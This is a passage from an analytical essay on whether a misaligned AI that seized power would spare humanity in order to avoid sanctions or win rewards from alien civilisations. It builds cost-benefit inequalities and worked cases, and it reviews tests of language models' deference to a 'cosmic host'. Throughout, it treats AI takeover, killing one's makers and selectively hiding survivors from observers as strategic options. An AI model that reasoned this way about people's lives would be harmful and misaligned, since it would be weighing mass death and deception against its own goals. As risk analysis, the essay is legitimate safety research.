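How common such AIs are depends on how often alien species solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. When his colleague Rob Bensinger asked how the future might turn out, Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, guessed that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He has little argument for the figure beyond a sense that the problem is hard but not extremely hard, and that many species would be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they faced it. A species with a hive mind, for example, would have no rival groups racing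 to build AI first.

If a third of species lose control to their own AIs, misaligned AIs could make up more than a third of the powers an AI would meet, since some species do not expand. Suppose that every misaligned AI expands but only half of the other civilisations do. Out of 300 civilisations, 100 would lose control to their AIs and 100 of the other 200 would expand, so half of the powers at the borders would be misaligned AIs. If the argument from aliens works, some of these AIs will have spared their makers, but for their own protection and not because they objected to the killing.

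The AI also has a reason to be more pessimistic than Soares, because its own makers failed to align it. Suppose it initially thought the failure rate among civilisations was equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Failure on Earth is nine times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so the AI should now be 90% sure of the higher rate, and the failure rate it expects elsewhere rises from 50% to 82%. On the same assumption about who expands, about nine in ten of the powers it could meet would be misaligned AIs. The shift is smaller if humans failed for reasons peculiar to them, as Soares suspects. But the argument from aliens applies only to an AI whose makers failed, so any AI it applies to has some reason to make this shift.

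*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a LessWrong post, uses the same uncertainty to defend the argument. The AI can't know whether alien AIs are loyal to their makers, so it should guard against the chance that a loyal one would punish it for killing its own. This assumes that a loyal AI would care about somebody else's makers, but it might serve a species that cares only about itself. Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with humans grudgingly and would kill them if humans were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly. He also thinks that most would not be happy to find us, partly because they could otherwise have had our galaxies.

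### Concern for the victims

Some aliens might simply mind that eight billion people died, but Yudkowsky expects that few would. According to *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a discussion on LessWrong, he thinks human kindness depended on so many accidents that perhaps 5% of alien species would share it, and that AIs built by machine learning have almost no chance of doing so. Kindness here means caring about what weaker creatures want. Liking the look of cows doesn't count, because someone who liked only that would be just as happy with better-looking cow-shaped objects.

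*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* replies that a mind with messy preferences, made of many loosely related parts, is quite likely to devote at least a trillionth of those preferences to kindness, and that natural selection would do almost nothing to remove so small an amount. The writer admits having no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind, but sees no reason to think humans are unusual.

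But a trillionth is too little to help. Suppose an AI's territory would end a billion light years away in every direction. If sparing people delayed the AI by a month, it would lose about an eighth of a billionth of what it would otherwise own. If a neighbour of the same size spent a trillionth of its own resources on rewarding the AI for sparing people, the AI would get back less than a hundredth of what it gave up, even if it were certain of the reward. If the AI thought the reward only 1% likely, the neighbour would have to care enough to spend about one part in 80 million of its resources to make up for the loss.

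Soares asks why the operators of a simulation, who might pay an AI to spare people, would spend their resources on humans rather than on giant gold obelisks or countless other things. Neighbouring aliens would have more reason to pay for humans than simulators would, because humans would be real and close by. But an alien civilisation that hears about thousands of others, as Hanson expects, will also hear about hundreds or thousands of dead species, and whatever it sets aside for victims has to cover all of them.

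Kind aliens would also have better uses for their influence than avenging the dead. Soares imagines humans meeting intelligent ants that are about to wipe out a small, harmless species in the ants' territory. He thinks humans should buy that species' safety through trade, because war would be so wasteful. Aliens who took the same approach to the AI would offer to pay for the safety of anyone it could still hurt. If that included humans, the AI would gain from having kept some alive.

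That is probably the clearest way for concern to produce a reward, but it has two weaknesses. First, an AI that had only stored brain scans could sell those instead. Soares expects that a misaligned AI might do this, and that the aliens would revive the people and give them somewhere to live. Second, aliens might realize that paying for the safety of captives encourages everyone to take captives. If they refused to pay on principle, the AI would get nothing for the people it had kept.

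Human governments already have disputes over how to treat beings of much lower status. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* concedes that humans might matter no more to superintelligences than honey bees have mattered to people, and mentions Australia's opposition to Japanese whaling. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over Antarctic whaling and won in March 2014, then signed a free trade agreement with Japan that July. Australians' concern for whales was sincere and strong enough to lead to a lawsuit, but it didn't stop the two countries from trading.

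### A taste for punishment

Punishing the AI would revive nobody, and it would usually harm the aliens too. Suppose trade would make each side 1% richer, and the aliens would give up at most a billionth of their resources to get justice for humanity. By refusing to trade, they would lose ten million times more than they were willing to give up. The AI should therefore expect the aliens to drop such a threat when the two sides meet.

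Some sanctions would profit the aliens, such as demanding better terms or seizing a few galaxies. Those threats are easy to believe, but aliens who could profit this way would do so however the AI had treated people, so such sanctions add nothing to r. The AI would be deterred from killing people only by a sanction that the aliens would not otherwise want to impose but are willing to impose because of the killing.

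People punish strangers at their own expense. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave one player 100 points to share with a second player who had none. A third player watched and could give up some of their own 50 points to punish the first player, who lost three points for each one given up. Almost two thirds of the watchers punished players who shared too little, though they had nothing to gain from it, and they gave up more points when a player had shared less.

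An evolved species might have a similar taste for punishment, which would make its threats believable because it would carry them out even when doing so did no good. But the watchers in the experiment gave up a few points on behalf of people like themselves, under a norm of fairness that everyone in the room understood. Fehr and Fischbacher also found that people who had themselves lost out punished much more heavily than watchers did, and in the AI's case everyone who lost out is dead. A species that had been redesigning itself for hundreds of millions of years would also have had plenty of time to drop a habit that it found wasted resources.

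### Deterring AIs that have never heard of the threat

Aliens might also punish the AI to deter others, as governments do when they imprison a murderer. But deterrence only works on those who know the law. The AI on Earth has to decide whether to spare humanity in its first years, before it meets the aliens, who may be a billion light years away and have told it nothing.

An AI that has never heard of the aliens' policy could still predict that they would punish it for killing humanity. This would give it an ordinary causal reason to spare people, because killing them would cause the punishment. But the policy has no physical effect on the decisions of AIs that made them without hearing of it. Aliens who considered only physical effects would see that the killing was long over and trade with the AI instead of punishing it. An AI that foresaw this would have no reason to fear them.

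The policy makes sense only to aliens who think that distant AIs are predicting their behavior, and who want those AIs to expect punishment. This is acausal reasoning, so the argument from aliens is close to the arguments it was meant to avoid. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces those arguments to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Contact still differs from acausal trade in one respect, because the punishment would physically happen to the AI later. But whether the aliens have any reason to punish it depends on a decision theory that they may not accept.

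Soares argues that a sufficiently careful AI would ignore the threat even then, because giving in to threats invites more of them. He thinks a threat could move such an AI only if those making it would carry it out even knowing that it made no difference, and he isn't sure that even this would be enough. If he is right, aliens who adopt the policy in order to influence AIs will fail to influence the careful ones. Only aliens who would punish the killing anyway, because they hate it, might succeed.

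People could try to make the unspoken policy explicit by sending aliens the request for reciprocity in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. One supporter compares this to shouting out of an open window that a man called Jack is in the room and about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether there are police outside. The post adds that the message would probably be in the AI's training data, so the AI would at least have come across the idea.

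The comparison overlooks that Jack already knows police exist and arrest murderers, whereas the AI would know only that humans had asked aliens to punish it. A reply from Andromeda would take at least five million years to arrive, so the AI would still have to guess whether anyone there had agreed. If the AI has taken over, humans also can't keep their side of the bargain.

Aliens could broadcast the rule ahead of their ships. An AI that received the broadcast and believed the threat would have a causal reason to obey. Nobody on Earth has detected such a broadcast. By the time the AI met aliens, there would also be few targets left to deter, because in Hanson's model expanding civilisations have by then taken most of the places where new makers could arise.

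### Keeping their own AIs in line

A power that relies on AI servants might punish a rebel AI to deter its own servants from rebelling. This motive avoids the timing problem, because the servants would hear about the punishment before deciding whether to rebel. An AI that had killed its makers could have the same motive, since it would want its distant colonies to stay loyal.

Something like this happened after people enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue freed themselves, defeated France and declared Haiti independent in 1804. France did not recognise the new state until 1825, when it sent warships and demanded 150 million francs in compensation for the former colonists. The United States, where slaveholders feared the example, waited until 1862, after most of the slave states had left the Union. American and British merchants traded with Haiti for much of that time.

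The comparison covers only the motives of the powers that refused recognition. An AI that exterminated humanity would not be ending a monstrous injustice, as the Haitians were. But those powers behaved much as a self-interested alien power might. They imposed a sanction that hurt Haiti badly and themselves little, let profitable trade continue despite it, and dropped it when Haiti agreed to pay or when slaveholders lost their hold on the government.

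They were also punishing the revolt itself. Slaveholders would have feared an independent Haiti however it had treated the colonists. Aliens who want to deter their own AIs from rebelling would likewise object to the takeover, which has happened whether or not the AI spares anyone. Only the extra punishment for the killing counts towards r. The AI might even do worse by sparing people, because the aliens could then demand that it hand power back to the survivors.

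An alien power hundreds of millions of years old also probably wouldn't still be worried about revolt. If its AIs could overthrow it, they would probably have done so by then. If it had built them so that they couldn't, or had put a monitor on every probe as Forethought suggests, it wouldn't need to punish anyone as a warning to them.

### Standing with other powers

Aliens who don't care about humans might still punish the AI because other aliens do. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that an AI that killed its makers could become a pariah, shut out of coalitions and resource-sharing agreements. A neighbour might then avoid the AI to protect its own reputation. Bostrom similarly suggests that one member of the cosmic host may want a newcomer to behave in a certain way only because a second member will notice and treat the first member differently.

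Links like these can make a sanction credible even when it is burdensome to impose, because a power that failed to join in would suffer for it. But they can support almost any rule. If everyone shuns those who trade with AIs that have no gold obelisks, then every AI has a reason to build obelisks. A rule that AIs must kill their makers could be enforced in the same way. To favour sparing people, the AI needs a reason to think that a rule of sparing one's makers is the one that became established.

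A rule against killing one's makers would apply to every AI, since each had makers, directly or indirectly, and it would be simple enough for any power to understand. But powers usually agree on rules that protect themselves, and all of them would benefit from a rule against breaking treaties or crossing borders. A rule about makers would protect creatures who have no say in the agreement, and it would condemn every member that had killed its makers.

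Bostrom's account of cosmic norms helps only a little in predicting whether aliens would punish or reward the AI, because he leaves open what the norms would require. He suggests that powerful civilisations might come to share norms because their preferences converge as they mature, because they meet and work out rules as people do, or because they model one another's choices from afar. He adds that even enemies can want a common rule, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbiter strong enough to stop them. He also leaves open whether each civilisation would have one vote in setting the norms or whether older or more powerful ones would have more. If votes depended on resources, AIs that had seized as much as they could would have a large say.

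A critic who examined Bostrom's draft on LessWrong in March 2026 questioned whether such norms could form at all when messages travel no faster than light. The critic defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect one another to follow and uphold by enforcing it or by holding back. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort counts as domination instead. Long delays leave little room for bargaining, so civilisations would have to settle on policies in advance and commit to them. They could also check compliance only at their borders, so a norm about what happened deep inside an AI's territory would be hard to enforce.

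The delays matter less between colonies on either side of a border, which could talk every day. But if the AI's territory were a billion light years across, neighbours on opposite sides of it would need at least two billion years to exchange a question and an answer. They could hardly agree on a joint response to the AI unless each had set out with the same policy. Copying a policy into every probe before launch would make it durable and perhaps credible, but the founders would have to choose it before meeting anyone it applied to, and their reason for doing so would still need explaining.

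### Aliens who would prefer the makers dead

Some aliens might treat the AI worse for having spared people. Bostrom's appendix on what the cosmic host would want from a new AI shows how this could happen, although he isn't discussing AIs that kill their makers.

He considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs. If alignment failures nearly always produced AIs with the same goal, the host might well prefer that humans fail too, because the new AI would help it get what it wants. These AIs would see a month's delay to rescue people as a waste of the galaxies lost in that month, and the survivors as a group that might one day take the galaxies back, so r is negative for them.

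The AIs would have to want the same outcome in the world, such as more paperclips anywhere. Bostrom points out that AIs that each want high reward for themselves are no use to one another.

If failures instead produce AIs with competing goals, Bostrom thinks the host may prefer that humans solve alignment, since it would then face one less greedy rival. He argues that human goals are fairly easy to satisfy, because we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. The host would probably care most about how cooperative the newcomer is. But this AI has already taken power and its goals are already set, so sparing a few billion people wouldn't make it less greedy. The delay would leave its rivals slightly more territory, but they would have no reason to reward it for that afterwards.

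Evolved aliens could also have reasons to wish that the AI had wiped out humanity. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* says that by racing to build superintelligence, humanity is risking every living world in its region. Aliens who had lost galaxies or inhabited planets to the AI might agree and blame the people who built it. They might also fear that a species careless enough to build one misaligned AI would build another. In either case, they would see the AI as protecting the people responsible.

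Aliens who put preventing suffering above everything else would care how the survivors had lived. If the AI had kept people cramped and frightened in captivity for five hundred million years, these aliens might consider that worse than killing them. To avoid that judgement, the AI would have to give people good lives. This would raise c a little, and could raise it a lot if it meant giving people more freedom.

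### What a sanction could take from the AI

If aliens decided to punish the AI, they would struggle to do much damage. Soares expects that powers holding many galaxies will all have reached the limits of technology before they meet. He expects that none will have an easy way to destroy another, and that all will get more of what they want by trading than by fighting a long war. Wars on Earth often happen because people get angry or misjudge each other, but he thinks ambitious civilisations would learn to avoid such wars as part of learning everything else.

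If aliens refused to trade with the AI, it might lose very little. Two powers with the same technology have no inventions to sell each other, and shipping matter between galaxies would rarely be worth the energy. They could still exchange things that depend on history, such as art or records of extinct life, and they could agree not to waste resources on guarding the border. An AI that wants only paperclips would have no interest in the art, but it would care about the agreement because it couldn't make paperclips from galaxies it had turned into weapons.

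A border war would be worse. Suppose the AI's territory is a sphere with a radius of 500 million light years, and one neighbour faces a twelfth of its surface. If the neighbour pushed that part of the border back by a million light years, the AI would lose about 0.05% of its territory, and if by 20 million, about 1%. Even the smaller loss is two million times what the AI would lose by starting a month late. So s can be far larger than c even if it is tiny by the standards of a war.

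The AI could lose everything only if most of its neighbours attacked, or if it met a far larger power. A dozen neighbours would heavily outnumber it, but they would have to act together across a billion light years, and each would be better off leaving the fighting to the others. They would also need a motive that justified a war lasting many millions of years. Fear of the AI might be enough, but anger about a species none of them had ever met almost certainly would not.

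A sanction's severity and likelihood are therefore linked, and multiplying a separate average for each would overstate the danger. It is better to estimate r as the chance that the killing changes how aliens treat the AI, and s as the AI's average loss among the aliens who would respond.

To estimate r, suppose half of the powers the AI could meet are misaligned AIs that don't care about its makers. Of the rest, suppose 5% are kind in Yudkowsky's sense, another 5% want to make an example of an AI that killed its makers, and half of each group would act on it. That is 2.5% of all the powers. If another 1.5% of all the powers would rather the makers were dead and would act on that, subtracting them leaves an r of 0.01.

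The result depends heavily on the mix of alien powers. If half of the evolved and loyal powers were kind, r would be about 0.12. If nine in ten of the powers were misaligned AIs and nothing else changed, r would be about −0.01, and the AI would have a reason to kill people under this version of the argument.

To estimate s, suppose that 90% of the aliens who respond only offer the AI worse terms, so it loses 0.1% of its resources. One in a thousand destroys the AI, and the rest fight over the border and take 1% of its resources. The average loss, s, is then about 0.3%, and a third of that comes from the aliens who destroy the AI. If one in a hundred destroyed it, s would be about 1.2%.

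## Combining the estimates, and whether an AI would act on them

Under moderate assumptions, a secure and extremely patient AI has reason to spare people, even if it thinks aliens are only slightly more likely to reward this than to resent it. An AI still fighting for control has almost no such reason. Both results come from putting rough numbers into the inequality q × o × r × s > c, which compares the AI's expected gain from aliens with the share of its resources needed to spare people.

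### Three worked cases

The cases below are illustrations, because nobody has measured q, o, r or s.

| Case | q (contact) | o (aliens find out) | r (net effect on their response) | s (share at stake) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.5 in 10,000 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5 in 10 million |
| Sceptical | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 billion |

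The middling r of 0.01 counts only rewards and punishments. It leaves out what survivors might tell aliens about the AI's character, because that could easily count against the AI. Adding the earlier guess of 0.02 for that effect would triple the product. The sceptical case uses a harsh value for o, a tenth of the lowest that seemed reasonable earlier.

The next table divides each product by three possible values for what the AI would lose by sparing people. The AI has reason to spare them wherever the result is above 1. Greenblatt suggests an upper limit of a billionth for a secure AI that keeps everyone alive. His figure for keeping people only as uploads is a trillionth, which is probably too low. A thousandth applies if sparing people would raise the AI's chance of losing power by one in a thousand.

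| Case | Cost of one trillionth | Cost of one billionth | Cost of one thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 450 million | 450,000 | 0.45 |
| Middling | 500,000 | 500 | 0.0005 |
| Sceptical | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

For a secure AI, the products are easier to understand as the delays they would justify. At Ord's rate, the AI loses about one part in five billion of its reachable resources with each year of delay. Saving people would therefore be worth a delay of about two million years in the favourable case, 2,500 years in the middling case and 18 days in the sceptical case. Greenblatt expects the delay to be under a month, so saving people would be close to worthwhile even in the sceptical case.

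An AI still fighting for control has to weigh the risk of defeat instead of delay. In the middling case, killing people would serve its goals better if sparing them would raise that risk by more than one in two million. In the favourable case, the limit is about one in 2,200. People who can still launch missiles or build a rival AI probably add more risk than either limit allows. Mass killing might provoke more resistance than it prevents, but then the AI would spare people for that reason alone. Either way, expecting to meet aliens would hardly affect its decision.

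### Which inputs decide the result

The cost varies the most, by a factor of a billion across the table. Between the sceptical and favourable cases, o varies by a factor of 500, r and s by 100 each, and q by only nine. Most of the relevant research is about q, but learning whether aliens are common would usually change the answer less than learning whether the AI had to fight for power. The exception would be discovering that life is almost impossibly rare, which could make q so small that the other estimates wouldn't matter.

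The sign of r matters more than its size. If r is zero, the whole product is zero, and if r is negative, a higher chance of contact strengthens the AI's reason to kill people.

If the AI is unsure whether r is positive or negative, it should use the average, weighted by probability. Suppose r is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the other inputs have their middling values. To justify a loss of one billionth, the average has to be above 0.00002, so the AI needs to be only 50.1% sure that r is positive. But at 49.9% it would have a reason to kill, and it is hard to see how any mind could estimate the tastes of aliens it had never met so precisely.

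r could easily turn negative, depending on the mix of powers the AI expects to meet. Under the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of 0.01, half of those powers are misaligned AIs, and r falls to zero if their share rises to 70%. An AI might well put the share above 70% if it took its own makers' failure to align it as evidence about other species.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong sign, because the factors aren't independent. Suppose the AI considers two pictures of the universe equally likely. In one, misaligned AIs have spread everywhere, so q is 0.9 and r is −0.01. In the other, most species keep control of their AIs and stay at home, so q is 0.1 and r is 0.03. The averages are 0.5 and 0.01, as in the middling case, and their product is 0.005. But the average of the two products is −0.003. Contact is much more likely in the universe where aliens would rather the makers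 were dead, so the AI should estimate r only for the powers it would meet.

### How patient the AI has to be

The AI gives up resources at once, but contact may be 500 million years away. Suppose it values everything a little less for each year it has to wait, by a fraction d. Sparing people is then worthwhile only if

**d < ln(q × o × r × s / c) / T**

where T is the number of years until contact and ln is the natural logarithm. In the middling case, with a cost of one billionth, the product is 500 times the cost. The logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, and dividing that by 500 million gives a limit of about 1.2 in 100 million a year. An AI at this limit would still care half as much about something 56 million years away as about the same thing today.

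The product of the favourable estimates is 900 times the product of the middling ones, but it raises the limit to only 2.6 in 100 million a year.

Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would care less about the distant rewards of power and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. That should rule out some impatient AIs, but not nearly enough. An AI that valued everything 1% less for each year of delay would still find a five-year takeover well worthwhile. Greenblatt treats impatience as a problem only when a month's delay reduces the value to the AI by much more than one part in a million. An AI at that threshold has a discount rate of about 1.2 in 100,000 a year, which is a thousand times too high for the middling case.

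Only aliens who are already here could matter to an AI that discounts the future. If there is a 1% chance that hidden aliens have seen everything, and r and s have their middle values, the expected benefit of sparing humanity is one in ten million, and the AI wouldn't have to wait long for it. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, the AI would lose about 8,000 times that benefit by starting a month late.

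### Waiting because killing is irreversible

An AI that can't settle these numbers might put off the question. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that only destroying people would make it certain that they are of no use to an AI in the long term. *Epistle to the Successor*, addressed to a future AI, adds that an AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to know far more later than it does now.

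That argument works well for a secure AI, which would lose only one part in five billion by pausing for a year. In the middle case, the pause is worthwhile if there is at least a one in 2,500 chance that what the AI learns will change its decision from killing humanity to sparing it. With much larger computers, the AI might work out how minds usually evolve, and from that, how many aliens would care about its makers.

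An AI that had waited a year would also need very little further reason to keep people alive, unless it thought they might rebel. Once people are in shelters, the AI has already given up most of what sparing them requires, and even in the sceptical case the benefit is about a billion times what it would lose by giving them a whole star. But in the sceptical case, a one in 100 billion chance of a successful rebellion would outweigh that benefit.

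If the AI spares people, it can also choose whether to tell the aliens about them. It could introduce the survivors to aliens who seemed likely to admire its restraint, and keep quiet if the aliens seemed likely to resent it. The survivors would be hundreds of millions of light years away, and hiding them is surely easier than inventing false ones. Suppose again that r is equally likely to be 0.01 or −0.01, which averages to zero. An AI that could always tell which kind of aliens it had met would gain in the first case and lose nothing in the second, so its effective r would be 0.005. With the other middling values, the product would be 250 times a loss of one billionth. It would be smaller if the AI sometimes misjudged the aliens, or if neighbouring aliens with different tastes shared information.

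None of this helps people much during a takeover. The AI could lose everything if it pauses and gives them time to fight back, and it has little time to study alien psychology while trying to win.

#### What an archive would leave undone

The usual reply is that the AI can make killing reversible by keeping an archive. *Epistle to the Successor* says that bringing back humanity and its ecosystem might take more resources than preserving them. I doubt this is true of the people, since an AI with thousands of galaxies could easily rebuild one planet's population. It is more plausible for the ecosystem, because the AI could not recover information it never recorded about a species.

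An archive might even be a better thing to sell. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expected stored copies to attract the widest range of buyers, and added that the AI could get several of them to bid against each other. The AI would lose only the buyers who insist that people, or the solar system, must have continued without a break.

Whether those customers matter depends on the size of the whole benefit. In the middling case, the benefit of sparing people is 500 times what the AI gives up, which is one billionth of its resources. Suppose the AI could openly offer an archive that took almost no resources to keep. Keeping people alive would still be worthwhile if at least one part in 500 of the benefit came from aliens whom an archive would not satisfy. In the earlier estimate of r, half of the aliens who would favour sparing people wanted to make an example of an AI that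 killed its makers, and an archive would not appease them. But their motives are the hardest to explain. If the AI thought that no such aliens existed, an archive could capture nearly all of the benefit, and the argument from irreversibility would then be a reason to preserve the records but not to keep people alive.

### Whether it would bother with something so small

Even if sparing people is worthwhile, the AI might never do it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources but have little to do with the rest of their work. A company with $100 billion in revenue could easily overlook a way to make another $50,000, which is the same share as the middling product of the estimates. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considers it plausible but unlikely that the AI would care slightly about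 people and still fail to act.

I agree that simple neglect is unlikely. Half a millionth of 20 billion galaxies is 10,000 galaxies, and an AI able to settle them all could presumably assign a few copies of itself to the question. But it also has to do so in time, which is harder. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* accepts that the argument needs an AI clever enough to reason about distant observers and patient enough to act on the conclusion. An AI might win a war with an engineered virus before it thought about aliens at all. Greenblatt is more hopeful, and thinks the AIs in the *AI 2027* scenario could probably have worked through acausal trade before they killed anyone. If so, they could easily have worked through the simpler argument about contact.

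The AI might also refuse on principle to act on remote possibilities. Many people distrust Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies a religious life, and a sensible AI might ignore any argument that resembled it.

But the probabilities here are mostly not that small. The net chance that sparing people improves the AI's treatment, q × o × r, is 4.5% in the favourable case and one in 2,000 in the middling case, and people buy insurance against less likely events. The full product in the middling case is much smaller than one in 2,000 because only a thousandth of the AI's resources is at stake. In the sceptical case, the chance is one in ten million, which an AI might reasonably treat as zero.

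An AI that never rounds small probabilities down to zero could decide to spare people mainly because of unlikely cases. Suppose it gives the sceptical numbers a 99% chance of being right and the favourable ones 1%. Its expected benefit is then 4.5 in a million, nine times the middling figure, and practically all of it comes from the 1%. If sparing people meant a loss of one billionth, an AI that averaged over its uncertainty would expect a benefit 4,500 times as large as the loss, while one that planned only for the case it thought most likely would not find sparing them worthwhile.

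Another weakness of Pascal's wager does apply here. A believer has to choose among many possible gods, who might want opposite things. The commenter who expected several bidders used this to argue that trade of any kind, with aliens or with anyone else, is probably less than 10% likely to leave people straightforwardly alive. Aliens might want countless things done with humans, few of which match what living humans want. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death. He may be right about bidders who care about people, but a collector of extinct species could outbid them without wishing anyone harm.

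### Tests on language models

Researchers can ask today's AI systems how they would weigh the wishes of powerful aliens, though they can't test a superintelligence. The 2026 project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* did this with language models, the systems behind chatbots. It gave the models constitutions, or written principles for them to follow, that combined the views of six imaginary delegates. Five delegates represented schools of ethics, such as Kantianism and consequentialism, and the sixth represented the cosmic host that Bostrom describes. The project varied the sixth delegate's weight from 0% to 90%.

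The project then gave the models 30 invented dilemmas. In each, they could put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or follow the norms of the cosmic host. The project tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3.1.

With no constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic host's norms 18% of the time. The Claude Opus models did so 3% to 7% of the time and mostly favoured human welfare, while the GPT models did so 0% to 11% of the time and mostly favoured reducing suffering. The constitution that gave the cosmic host 90% weight raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 17 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.6's changed by only 3 points. Claude Opus 4.5 favoured human welfare much less often under this constitution, but nearly all of the shift went to reducing suffering. GPT-5.4 barely changed,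 and GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic host less often than it had with no constitution.

Gemini didn't seem to be reacting only to the mention of aliens. Gemini 3 Pro's figure rose by 25 points under another constitution, which left out aliens and simulations and told the model to choose as if it were setting a policy for all similar agents. But that constitution also dropped the strict priority on preventing suffering, which may explain part of the difference.

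When the constitution gave the cosmic host only 10% weight, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 15 points less often than with no constitution. An AI that hedged against unlikely but powerful aliens would be unlikely to do that. But in two panel discussions, the model's responses firmly described this constitution as expressing 90% confidence, so it may have misinterpreted the number.

The samples are very small. Most models answered each dilemma three times, and some only once. With 30 dilemmas, a shift of 17 points amounts to about five changed answers, and a shift of 3 points to one. The newest Claude and GPT models on the project's list in May 2026 were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their makers have since replaced. Results can change quickly between versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted by 12 points under the 90% constitution, compared with 17 for its predecessor.

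None of the dilemmas was about whether an AI that had seized power should spare its makers. That is the main problem with the tests, and larger samples would not fix it. The dilemmas set the cosmic host's norms against human welfare, so a model that followed those norms could be choosing against people. The companies had also trained most of the models to care about people, whereas the argument from aliens concerns an AI that doesn't. And a model's answer to a story, given after a set of instructions, is poor evidence of what an AI with real power and its own goals would do. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, the companion essay to the tests, cautions that Bostrom's idea rests on assumptions about the motives of superintelligences and aliens that need better support, but the tests can't provide that support.

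The decision theory of a future AI is just as hard to predict. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* considers an AI that prefers whichever act would be the best news about its future. It might spare people because restraint suggests that it will get on with others, or kill them because ruthlessness suggests that it will survive. The project asked some of the same models 81 questions about decision theory. Under the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards this way of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12 and GPT-5.1's moved 6. If a page of instructions can shift a model's stated decision theory that far, today's answers are weak evidence of which one a superintelligence would settle on.

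### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths

Greenblatt gives the only overall forecast among these writers. He guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50% of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their considered wishes, or alters them so much that they become someone else.

He reaches that estimate in steps. He thinks it 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. After allowing for stronger motives, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds 4% for an AI that wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and 5% for killing during the takeover. In later comments he was more pessimistic, giving a 35% chance that industrial growth kills more than half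 of all people and a 25% chance that it causes something close to extinction.

These figures don't show how much the prospect of meeting aliens would protect people. Greenblatt's 85% combines an AI's own concern for people with anything it might get in return for keeping them alive, including through acausal trade, rewards from whoever might be running a simulation, and deals with aliens it meets. When a commenter asked how much came from trade, he guessed 60%, but he didn't divide that between aliens the AI could meet and trading partners it never could.

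His estimates suggest a limit on how many deaths the prospect of meeting aliens could prevent. He expects that a small motive to spare people would prevent deaths from industrial growth, but not deaths from the takeover itself or from an AI that wants people dead. If the prospect of meeting aliens prevented every death from industrial growth and no others, his original figures would still imply about a 9% chance of extinction, and about 30% of people would die on average.
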